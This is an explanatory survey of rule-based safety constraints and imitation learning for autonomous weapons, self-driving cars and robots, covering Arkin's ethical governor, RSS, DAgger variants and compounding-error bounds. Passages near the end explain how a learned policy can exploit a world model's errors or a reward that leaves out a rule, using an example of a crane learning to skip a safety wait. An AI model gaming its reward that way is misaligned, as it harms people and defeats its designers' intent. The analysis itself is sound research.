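He also suspects that Arkin's vocabulary makes the case look stronger than it is. Arkin's broader design includes a variable called "guilt" that rises whenever the system registers an ethical violation. The machine stops firing when this variable passes a set threshold. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests "weapons disabler" as a less misleading name. His criticism of the name is fair, but a weapon that shuts down after repeated violations could still be useful.

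Arkin's conclusion is more modest than some of his phrasing. He claims that machines could outperform soldiers "but not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium on deploying them until someone has shown that they meet international standards. He objects to a permanent ban because it would end the research that could settle the question. The two men are therefore closer on present policy than their titles suggest. They disagree about what to expect from the research, and Arkin's surveys cannot resolve that because they cover only soldiers, not machines.

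Sparrow questions whether human soldiers' conduct is the right standard. Suppose other soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills only two cannot cite their record as a defense, because the law forbids all such killings. By this reasoning, the proper standard is perfect compliance, even if people rarely achieve it. Arkin could answer that the lower rate still spares one civilian in three. Sparrow grants that this is a strong argument for anyone who judges only by the number of deaths, but he thinks the ethics of war involves more.

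The later article *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls Arkin's case for moral gains by far the most compelling of its kind, but advises readers not to dwell on his architecture, parts of which it considers dated.

### Who answers for the outcome

A court can try a soldier who unlawfully kills a civilian, but Sharkey sees no clear way to decide who is to blame if a machine does so. The candidates include the commander who sent it, the programmer, the manufacturer and the officials who approved it. He thinks more civilians could die without accountability to enforce the law.

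Arkin answers that a robot is a weapon like any other, so a human must always bear responsibility for its use. Bellaby agrees that people remain responsible, but regards this as a reason not to build such machines. He places most of the responsibility on commanders and policymakers, who have a duty to know what their weapons will do. With a machine that learns, they would be liable for decisions they could neither control nor reasonably predict.

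That last objection is weaker against written rules than against a clone, because written rules leave evidence of who decided what, even though they cannot settle how to divide the blame. The governor records the constraint behind each refusal, and an investigator can find out who approved that constraint. A cloned policy consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody approved any of them as a rule of conduct.

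### Driving rules that come with a proof

The best-known civilian counterpart is a set of rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns the legal "duty of care", which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, let others give you the right of way rather than taking it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

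"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues against relying on test driving to prove that a car is safe. It estimates that human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and engineers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Even a test that long could mislead. A car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours would have about a 37 percent chance of finishing the test without one, and the result would then look the same as that of a car that never crashes.

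RSS replaces the test miles with a calculation. For two cars in one lane, traveling in the same direction, the rear car must keep a gap of at least

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the highest acceleration it might have before responding, $b_r$ is the braking it can be relied on to apply, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking expected from the front car. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, assuming it speeds up until it responds. The last term is the front car's stopping distance.

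*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for $\rho$, and 2, 4 and 8 meters per second squared for $a_{\text{acc}}$, $b_r$ and $b_f$. When both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (45 miles per hour), the required gap is 6 + 0.09 + 53.05 − 25, or about 34 meters. If the actual gap shrinks below this, the rear car must respond within 0.3 seconds by braking at 4 meters per second squared or harder.

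The proof considers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows for while the rear car accelerates until it responds. Because the front car brakes harder, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The formula keeps the gap above zero at both moments, so the cars cannot collide at any time between them. If every driver followed the full set of rules and every assumption held, there would be no crashes.

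The proof guarantees safety only if those assumptions hold. Suppose a wet road halves the braking of both cars. The required gap rises from 34 to 62 meters, and a car that still uses the dry-road values will follow far too closely while passing its own safety check. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that the equations need correct measurements, and that few people would want to use a car that always kept the worst-case distance needed on an icy hill. It proposes dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own proof.

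Somebody also has to choose the rule's values. If $b_f$ is very large, the rule treats every car ahead as if it could stop dead, and traffic can't flow normally. If it is too small, the front car may brake harder than the rule assumes, and the guarantee no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. Operators' records can still inform the choice. Hasuo's sample values come from a study that calibrated RSS with data from everyday driving.

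This approach has entered the industry's standards, though in a looser form. The engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. According to IEEE's working group, it covers the minimum assumptions developers must consider about the foreseeable behavior of other road users. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reports that the group drew on RSS among other work, but kept the standard technology neutral and intended it as a baseline for governments. IEEE (2026) lists an amendment published in May. Researchers are still adapting RSS itself, as in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

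RSS works as a written rule because "too close" can be defined by speeds and distances, whereas "combatant" cannot. But RSS covers much less than a traffic code. For example, a car can roll through a stop sign at an empty crossing with a clear view without breaking any of the five rules. A written rule can also contain an operator's bad habit, as Tesla's rolling-stop feature did, although an explicit rule is easy to identify and switch off.

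RSS and the ethical governor both restrict a controller that must get its skill at driving or flying elsewhere. Hasuo describes an arrangement in which a complex controller, possibly a neural network, drives the car while a simple program monitors the safe distance. When the car is about to violate the RSS condition, the program hands control to a second, simpler controller that brakes. Engineers can prove that this works without understanding the network, but they need a rule for each type of driving scenario. There are a huge number of these types, and the network drives unchecked in any that lacks a rule.

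## The case for copying first and correcting afterwards

People who favor copying first and correcting afterwards use the operator's log to train an initial policy. This policy can usually drive a car or fold a shirt on some attempts. Engineers can then run it, see where it goes wrong, and train it further on what happened, using a person's corrections, a numerical reward, or both.

Copying first and correcting afterwards addresses the shortage of recoveries in operators' logs. Two earlier remedies, NVIDIA's shifted camera images and Arentz's simulated turbulence, required guessing what sort of trouble a clone would meet, which is unnecessary if the clone runs the machine itself.

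### Labeling the states that the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the standard procedure. They called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. Record an operator doing the task and clone a first policy from the log.
2. Let that policy control the machine, and record the states it reaches.
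3. Have the operator label each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. Add the new state-action pairs to the log, keep all the old ones, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy did best in validation.

DAgger trains the policy by ordinary behavior cloning and changes only which states the log contains. Suppose a cloned car drifts half a meter to the left on a bend. The driver never did this, so the log has no frame from that position and the policy has to extrapolate. Under DAgger, the driver labels the frame recorded there "four degrees right", and the next policy learns from that example.

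Early policies can be so bad that they mostly reach states no later policy will visit. DAgger therefore lets the operator make some of the decisions while it collects data. In round $i$ the machine follows the mixture

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi_{op} + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

where $\hat\pi_i$ is the current learned policy and $\beta_i$ is the probability that the operator's action is the one carried out. The first round normally uses $\beta_1 = 1$, which is plain demonstration. Dropping to zero straight afterwards often works best in practice.

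Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. The policy was a linear formula that set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Behavior cloning did not improve as a human player recorded more laps, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 labeled images per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. With an earlier method by two of the same researchers, which chose at random among several learned policies, the kart still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

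The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the "operator" was a near-optimal planning program. The cloned controller often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from farther back, so its records never included Mario standing right beside the obstacle, however many stages it played. DAgger's policies also got stuck there at first, but they received labels for that position and learned to get out.

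The experiments used games with a fixed track or easy stages, but the result fits the theory. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger can keep the learner's extra loss, compared with the operator's, roughly proportional to the length of the task, provided the operator could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. Like other guarantees for imitation, this one covers only how much worse the learner performs than the operator. If the operator labels a state with a bad action, DAgger trains the policy to take it.

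### Letting a human take over

DAgger is awkward to use with a real machine and a human driver, partly because it lets a half-trained policy drive the car. If the driver labels states live while the policy steers, turning the wheel has no effect on the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people need to feel the machine respond in order to control it well. When DAgger passes control back and forth at random, as it does when $\beta_i$ lies between zero and one, the controls seem to lag and drivers may overcorrect. Pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by overcorrecting in a similar way.

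"Human-gated" DAgger is an alternative in which the policy drives until the supervisor judges that the car is in an unsafe state. The supervisor then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety without interruption, and returns control. The program adds only these recoveries to the log before retraining.

Kelly and colleagues tried this on a road with two lanes in the same direction, where the policy had to weave between stationary cars placed about every 30 meters, each in a randomly chosen lane. All the methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labels, and then trained for five more rounds with about 2,000 new labels per round. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the others. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made the human's labels worse.

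They repeated the comparison on a real car, with the obstacles still simulated. A safety driver watched the road while a second driver, who could see the obstacles, gave commands through an extra wheel and pedals. The table covers five obstacle layouts. Lower numbers in the last column mean steering more like the human's.

| | Collisions | Road departures | Difference from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
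| Behavior cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

Kelly and colleagues warn that there was too little driving for statistical confidence. The difference between one collision and none could easily be luck. Although behavior cloning's six road departures are more suggestive, they show that some correction helps but reveal little about which kind.

The takeovers also produced a warning signal. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the program measured how far their commands disagreed, which Kelly and colleagues call *doubt*. It logged the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the trained policy had about 12 times as many collisions per meter, and about 20 times as many road departures, when it started from a state above the threshold rather than below it. Engineers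 could use such a signal to hand control to a more cautious program, like the braking controller in Hasuo's arrangement, without first writing a rule for each type of scenario.

### Learning from the moments when nobody takes over

HG-DAgger discards everything recorded while the policy was driving. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Expert Intervention Learning* that this wastes information. A supervisor presumably leaves the wheel alone when they think the driving is good enough and grabs it when they think the last few moments were bad.

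Their method, EIL, learns a score $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, where lower is better. The policy always picks the action with the lowest score. Each run supplies three kinds of constraint:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\le 0 && \text{while the supervisor lets the policy drive}\\
Q(s,a) &> 0 && \text{just before a takeover}\\
Q(s,a_{op}) &< Q(s,a') && \text{during a takeover, for every other action } a'
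\end{aligned}
$$

In training, the penalty for each violation equals its size. If the supervisor accepted an action that scores 0.3, the penalty is 0.3, and training lowers the score.

HG-DAgger uses only the last constraint, so it can produce a policy that recovers perfectly from bad states but keeps entering them. In a small example from Spencer and colleagues, going left at a fork always leads to a state where the supervisor steps in, and going right does not. A learner that always goes left and then copies the recovery exactly makes no error by HG-DAgger's measure, so it never learns to go right. EIL penalizes the left turn because a takeover always follows.

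The comparison used a one-tenth-scale car that had to get around a sharp corner. At each step the car chose among 64 short maneuvers. The first two columns give the number of samples each method needed before it reliably avoided collisions.

| | Samples from the human | Total samples | Jerkiness of final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | over 1,680 (never succeeded) | over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
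| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger stopped hitting the wall soonest, but its car weaved jerkily around the corner. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which came mostly from abrupt rescues. The supervisor drove smoothly in ordinary demonstrations, so the corrections had introduced the flaw. EIL needed more driving, but it also learned from the smooth stretches where the supervisor had not intervened, and it ended up driving much more like the human.

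The learner also did best when the supervisor stepped in neither too readily nor too rarely. Spencer and colleagues found this in simulation, where the supervisor was a program and they could set precisely how readily it took over. If it took over at the slightest imperfection, the learner couldn't reach varied states and needed more help. The learner was also taught very little by a supervisor that hardly ever took over.

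### Adding a reward to imitation

In these methods, a person has to supply every correction, and the policy improves only as far as that person's judgment allows. Reinforcement learning gets its feedback from a reward instead. Learning from scratch this way is slow and can be dangerous on a real machine, because the policy must find good behavior by chance. Training on human records first gives the policy sensible behavior to improve.

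The self-driving company Waymo tested the combination on a large scale. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximize

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln \pi(a_j\mid s_j)$$

The first term is the expected total reward in simulated driving, with later rewards counting slightly less. The second measures agreement with the $M$ state-action pairs in the log, as in behavior cloning, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training alternated between the two from the start, with one imitation update for every eight reinforcement updates. The log is meant to guide the policy in common situations, and the reward is meant to guide it where the log has few relevant examples.

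The reward consisted only of penalties for coming within a meter of another vehicle or the road's edge, and for leaving the road. A car that passed 0.4 meters from a parked van, for example, had a collision reward of −0.6. Lu and colleagues kept the reward this simple because nobody has a good formula for "good driving", and they expected the policy to learn the rest by imitation.

The driving log covered over 100,000 miles in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss, and the policies below all trained on the riskiest tenth. A policy fails if it collides or leaves the road, and its progress is the distance it covers compared with the human driver's.

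| | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, unselected scenes | Progress, unselected scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Lu and colleagues report that their method had 38 percent fewer failures on the hardest scenes than closed-loop imitation, which trains a policy in the simulator to match human driving over a whole run. It had 55 percent fewer than plain behavior cloning. On unselected scenes, though, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than their method and drove farther. As the researchers had predicted, the reward helped most in situations where the log held few examples, but it made the car more hesitant elsewhere.

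In the simulator, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so a policy that drove more slowly than the original human might be hit from behind by a car that would have braked in reality. The team examined 40 failures of each method, and 15 of the combined method's failures were of this general kind, compared with 6 for closed-loop imitation. The combined method's real advantage could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

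Reinforcement learning alone did badly here, which supports copying first. That result is not universal, since Xiong and colleagues' planner beat the human score on NAVSIM without any human driving to copy.

### Robots that practice

Some of the most impressive results come from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose robots learn household and factory jobs. The company describes its method, Recap, as a mixture of coaching and practice. An expert coaches the robot by taking over by remote control to show it how to fix a mistake, and the robot practices by repeating the task and learning from how each attempt turned out.

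Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, explain the details. The starting point is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, followed by demonstrations of the particular task. The robot then makes a batch of attempts, with an expert taking over in some of them. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward at step $t$ is

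$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the end, if the attempt succeeded}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end, if it failed}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. A second network learns to predict the total reward still to come, $V(o_t)$, from what the robot observes. For an attempt on its way to success, this is minus the number of steps remaining. The program can now judge a stretch of $N$ steps by its *advantage*:

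$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the second network predicts that a robot folding a shirt has 100 steps to go. Ten steps later, the prediction is 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the original prediction. If it instead drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 120, the advantage is −10 − 120 + 100 = −30.

The program labels each action "positive" or "negative" according to whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. It then trains the policy to reproduce all the recorded actions, with this label as an additional input. When engineers deploy the robot, they set the label to "positive". The policy can learn from clumsy attempts this way without repeating them.

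Amin and colleagues tested the robots on folding laundry, making espresso with a professional machine and assembling cardboard boxes. On the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and cut failures by about half, compared with a policy that had only learned from demonstrations of the task. Success rates passed 90 percent on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

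Practice improved output unevenly. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without takeovers raised output by half. For box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original level after the second. All the comparisons are with other policies, so they show that practice improved on cloning, but not that the robots outperformed their human teachers.

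In a smaller experiment on correcting a flaw, Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt in a position from which the cloned policy often folded it wrongly. They counted an attempt as successful only if the collar ended up centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no takeovers or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. People only had to judge which shirts had come out right, and the reward contained no instructions on how to fold them.

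*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a large gain from a weaker start. Robots first learned four tasks from only 40 to 200 demonstrations each. Reinforcement learning then raised their average success rate from 43 to 75 percent, and from 33 to 83 percent on a task with a cup. The feedback came from a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. Gao and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit such a model's errors, and so do better in the model's predictions than in reality. The researchers measured this improvement on physical robots, so it cannot be just an artifact of the model.

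Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) argues that robots can refine skills that are hard to demonstrate by trying and adjusting. Picking up a screwdriver is easy to demonstrate, but lining it up quickly with a tiny screw is much harder. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects the whole field to follow the same path as language models, with imitation on a huge scale followed by reinforcement learning in simulation.

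### Supervisors who share the operator's habits

The results so far mostly concern mistakes that any supervisor would recognize, such as hitting a wall or dropping a sleeve. Habits that the supervisor shares with the policy are harder to correct, because a takeover shows only what the supervisor dislikes. For example, a supervisor who rolls through stop signs might be training a car that has learned to do the same. With DAgger, the supervisor would label the approach to the sign with a rolling stop. With HG-DAgger, the supervisor would not take over, so the habit from the original log would stay. EIL does worst, because it would count the absence of a takeover as evidence that rolling through is good enough and train the policy accordingly.

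Recap also relies heavily on the supervisor. It labels every action during a takeover "positive", whatever the outcome, which Amin and colleagues call reasonable on the assumption that experts always correct well. They also concede that even experts cannot maintain consistent quality, and that taking over is itself disruptive. They therefore use takeovers to correct large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find by itself, and use the reward to improve details such as speed.

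Inconsistent supervisors cause a different problem. Spencer and colleagues tested EIL and HG-DAgger in a simple racing game, using a supervisor program that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. Both methods learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. The researchers think a novice human would have much the same effect, though they didn't test one. In the experiment with the small car, they had trained the human to take over as consistently as possible.

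Supervisors also react late. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly spot and respond to danger. In EIL, a delay also corrupts the labels. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, which was about three meters of driving for their small car. A full-size car at highway speed covers about 30 meters in one second. If the supervisor hesitates for two seconds and the program marks only the last second as bad, it records the first 30 meters of a dangerous approach as good driving. Staying alert presumably gets harder as the policy improves and takeovers become rarer. Spencer and colleagues claim only that their method reduces the burden on the supervisor. A fall in takeovers is not a reliable sign of progress either, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, withholding help that a robot needs can make it less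 safe.

Defenders can answer that a person can add the labels afterwards instead of live, because DAgger needs only the states that the policy reached and a label for each. The labeler can then pause the recording, check the traffic code or ask a colleague. This removes both the danger and the time pressure. It could even remove violations that the operators committed because they were in a hurry, since the labeler is not.

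Spencer and colleagues describe offline labeling as mentally demanding, and the labeler still cannot feel how the machine responds. A person looking at a paused image can easily say that the car should stop, but may have little idea whether the wheel should turn four degrees or six. Tesla's reviewers in Utah avoid this problem by marking driving as good or bad instead of supplying the steering. But a labeler who thinks rolling stops are harmless will approve them even with time to think, unless the company tells its labelers to apply a stricter standard than their own.

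### Rewards that leave something out

A reward function applies the same standard on every run, whereas human operators get tired, but it covers only what its designers included. Waymo's experiment shows this on a small scale. The reward covered collisions and road edges, and the combined method clipped fewer objects and left the road less often than closed-loop imitation. But in 7 of its 40 examined failures, the combined method caused a collision by entering the wrong lane or merging badly, while closed-loop imitation had no failures of this kind. Lu and colleagues note that the reward did not cover obeying traffic rules, so the policy had only the habits it had learned from human drivers, and training for a different goal can weaken those habits.

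Recap's reward counts success and time, so it favors any shortcut that the people judging the attempts do not count as a failure. Suppose it were used to train the crane whose operator should let the load stop swinging before lowering it. A lift takes 60 steps with the wait and 45 without it, but skipping the wait damages something once in 100 lifts. With $C_{\text{fail}}$ set at 1,000, waiting loses 60 points and not waiting loses an average of 45 + 10 = 55, so training would teach the crane to break the rule, even if the operators in the log had always followed it. With $C_{\text{fail}}$ at 2,000, not waiting loses an average of 65 points, so the crane would learn to wait.

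Designers can add what is missing. When Lu and colleagues included a small reward for progress, the car covered considerably more ground without becoming much less safe, but a large reward made it less safe. They list traffic rules and passenger comfort as natural additions. For the crane, the people judging each lift could count a swinging load as a failure, much as Amin and colleagues did with the collar. Recap also pauses between rounds of training, and Gao and colleagues note that this lets engineers test each new policy independently before the robot uses it.

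All of these remedies require somebody to notice the problem first. Anyone who looks at the shirt can see a collar facing the wrong way, but a load that was still swinging when it touched down may leave no trace in the result. A judge who has spent years lowering loads that way may not think to look for signs of swinging.

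## Whether small copying errors grow into large ones

Correcting a clone takes supervisors' time and is most useful where plain copying goes badly wrong. A clone that agrees with its operator on 99 decisions out of 100 may be good enough, depending on what happens after the one where they differ. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, 2017) describes an early bad case. ALVINN, a neural network that learned from human driving in the late 1980s, would drift to the side of the road and could not get back, because its log had no examples of recovering. One small error put the car in an unfamiliar position, where the next decision was likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this *compounding error*, and it adds to the copying shortfall.

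### From one wrong decision to a lost run

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the classic result for a clone and an operator who choose from a short list of actions, such as brake, hold and accelerate. The clone picks a different action from the operator with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states the operator visits. Each decision earns between zero and one point.

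As long as the clone keeps picking the operator's actions, the two pass through the same states and earn the same score. The chance that they differ at least once in $H$ decisions is at most $\varepsilon H$. After the first difference, the clone may be in a state that the log does not cover. In the worst case it then loses a point on every decision, up to $H$ points in all. Multiplying the two gives

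$$J(\pi_{op}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon H \times H \;=\; \varepsilon H^2$$

A clone that recovers immediately loses only one point per error, so its expected shortfall is $\varepsilon H$.

Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and a run has 100 decisions. A controller that never recovers from its first error is still on course after $t$ decisions with probability $0.99^t$. The expected number of steps it spends off course is

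$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^t\big) \;=\; 100 - 99\,\big(1-0.99^{100}\big) \;\approx\; 37$$

A controller that recovers at once spends about one step off course. The difference between it and a controller that never recovers is much smaller in short runs. The controller that never recovers spends about half a step off course over 10 decisions and about two steps over 20. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss, which is consistent with the $H^2$ term. The growth slows in longer runs because a controller can't be off course for longer than the whole run, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of $H$ and $\varepsilon H^2$.

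In this example the bound is 100, well above 37, because it allows for errors that all come at the start. A clone might get the first decision wrong in one run out of ten, never recover, and otherwise make no errors. Its average error rate over 100 decisions would be 0.001, yet it would lose 10 points per run on average, which is exactly $0.001 \times 100^2$. If the same errors were spread evenly over the run, it would lose about 5.

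DAgger, which has the operator label the states that the clone reaches, changes the calculation. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can cost if the operator takes over straight afterwards. After enough rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies satisfies

$$J(\pi_{op}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; u H \varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy on the states the clones reached over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with the horizon. The bound is an improvement if the situation is *recoverable*, meaning the operator could get back to normal within a few steps, so that $u$ stays small.

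NVIDIA prepared its training images on the assumption that a driver could return to the lane center within two seconds, or 60 decisions at 30 per second. If each decision off course adds a one-point penalty, then $u$, the most that one mistake can add to the total, is about 60. On a ten-minute drive of $H = 18{,}000$ decisions, the factor $uH$ in DAgger's bound is 300 times smaller than the $H^2$ in the bound for plain cloning. But if a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, no driver can recover, so $u$ is as large as the number of decisions left in the drive, and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for plain cloning.

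### Longer runs without extra errors

For years the $H^2$ bound was the standard argument against plain behavior cloning. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is too pessimistic for a common kind of cloning. They also start from the chance that the clone and the operator differ at least once in a run. The older analysis estimated this chance by adding up the error rates of $H$ separate decisions. Foster and colleagues instead bound it for the run as a whole, which gives

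$$J(\pi_{op}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of logged runs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies, 14,000 logged runs and 95 percent confidence, the shortfall is at most 1 percent of $R$, whether a run has 50 decisions or 18,000. If every decision can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$, so the shortfall grows in proportion to $H$ rather than $H^2$.

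The result holds only if the engineers train the policy with the log loss, the average of $-\ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$, instead of counting wrong predictions. Adding up the log loss over a run gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose all the operator's actions in that run, so the training objective covers whole runs.

They must also use one policy for every time step, as a car normally does, so that each run supplies many examples of the same rule. With a separate policy for each step, the number of candidate policies grows so fast with $H$ that the quadratic dependence returns. The operator must also be *deterministic*, always taking the same action in the same state, and the candidates must include the operator's own policy.

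Under these conditions, no interactive method can improve on plain cloning in every problem. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had reached a similar conclusion about DAgger in the worst case. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in many problems, and they construct some where it helps enormously.

Experiments tested the theory on two simulated tasks. In Walker2d, a two-legged figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and runs lasted 50 to 500 decisions. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, runs lasted 50 to 300 decisions. Rewards were scaled so that longer runs did not earn higher totals. The clones' shortfall hardly changed with length in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow with length, but the longer problems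 also needed a more complex policy.

The operators in these tests were neural networks. The team made them deterministic by always using their average or most likely action, and gave each clone the same architecture as the network it copied. The tests therefore met the theorem's conditions by design. They also don't show that the log loss was responsible for the results, because clones trained on squared error did about as well in Walker2d.

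### Operators who vary

Human operators do not always respond to the same situation in the same way. Foster and colleagues prove that for such *stochastic* experts the quadratic dependence can return. The shortfall can be as large as a constant times

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the operator's random choices affect the outcome. In the worst case $\sigma$ is as large as $H$, so if runs become twice as long, keeping the shortfall at the same number of points takes four times as many of them. For a consistent operator it takes twice as many. DAgger cannot escape this limit either.

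Inconsistency does the most damage when a single choice affects much of the run. For the crane operator who lets the load stop swinging on 70 lifts out of 100, each choice affects one point and has no effect on the next lift. When no single action can change the final score by more than a fixed amount, $\sigma^2$ and the number of runs needed grow only in proportion to $H$. A driver who is inconsistent about when to start overtaking on a narrow road is a harder case, because a late start can ruin everything that follows.

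Foster and colleagues compare the clone with the operator's average performance, including slips. Engineers might prefer a clone that performs as the operator would without slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this harder goal in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. In their model, a slip replaces the intended action with probability $\eta$ at each decision. They prove that a learner with only the logs may need a number of runs that grows like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, which is one divided by the chance that a run of $H$ decisions has no slips. If the operator slips once per 100 decisions on average, about 37 percent of 100-decision runs have no slips, compared with about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 decisions.

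If the operator labels the states that the clone reaches, the requirement grows only as a power of $H$, even though the labels contain slips at the same rate. A slip in a label adds one wrong example but, unlike a slip at the controls, doesn't change where the machine goes next.

These are also worst cases. Camacho and Brazdil's clones flew more steadily than their pilot after training on 45 simulated turns, probably because an accidental movement of the stick is easy to correct and the log includes the pilot's corrections. Sriraman and colleagues tested their method on arithmetic problems, not on machines.

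### When actions are continuous

All these bounds depend on how often the clone and the operator choose different actions. That count is useless for steering, because the clone's action will differ from the driver's at practically every decision, even if only by turning the wheel 4.01 degrees instead of 4.00. The size of the difference matters more, as does whether it grows or fades.

Suppose a car is one millimeter off the driver's path and the deviation grows by 10 percent at each decision. After 100 decisions, the car is nearly 14 meters off. If the deviation instead shrinks by 10 percent each time, the controller can add another millimeter of error at every decision and never be more than 10 millimeters off. Engineers call a system *stable* if deviations fade like this. A crane's load is stable without anyone at the controls because its swinging gradually dies down, but a pole balanced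 on a cart is not.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a clone's errors in operation can exceed its errors on the log by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the machine is stable both by itself and under the operator's control. This holds for "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to the state and add either no randomness or the same amount in every state.

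The proof uses two machines that cannot be distinguished using the log. Each has an operator whose corrections keep that machine steady but would destabilize the other. A clone that copies the corrections closely will therefore destabilize one of the two machines. A clone that did nothing would be safe on both, but it would not be imitating either operator. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system and found that random actions led to larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy.

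If the machine is unstable without control, copying errors provably grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only from the operator's runs, even if the policy is more complex. Avoiding this requires interacting with the operator or the machine, or recording runs that vary enough to show what the operator does when the machine is slightly out of position.

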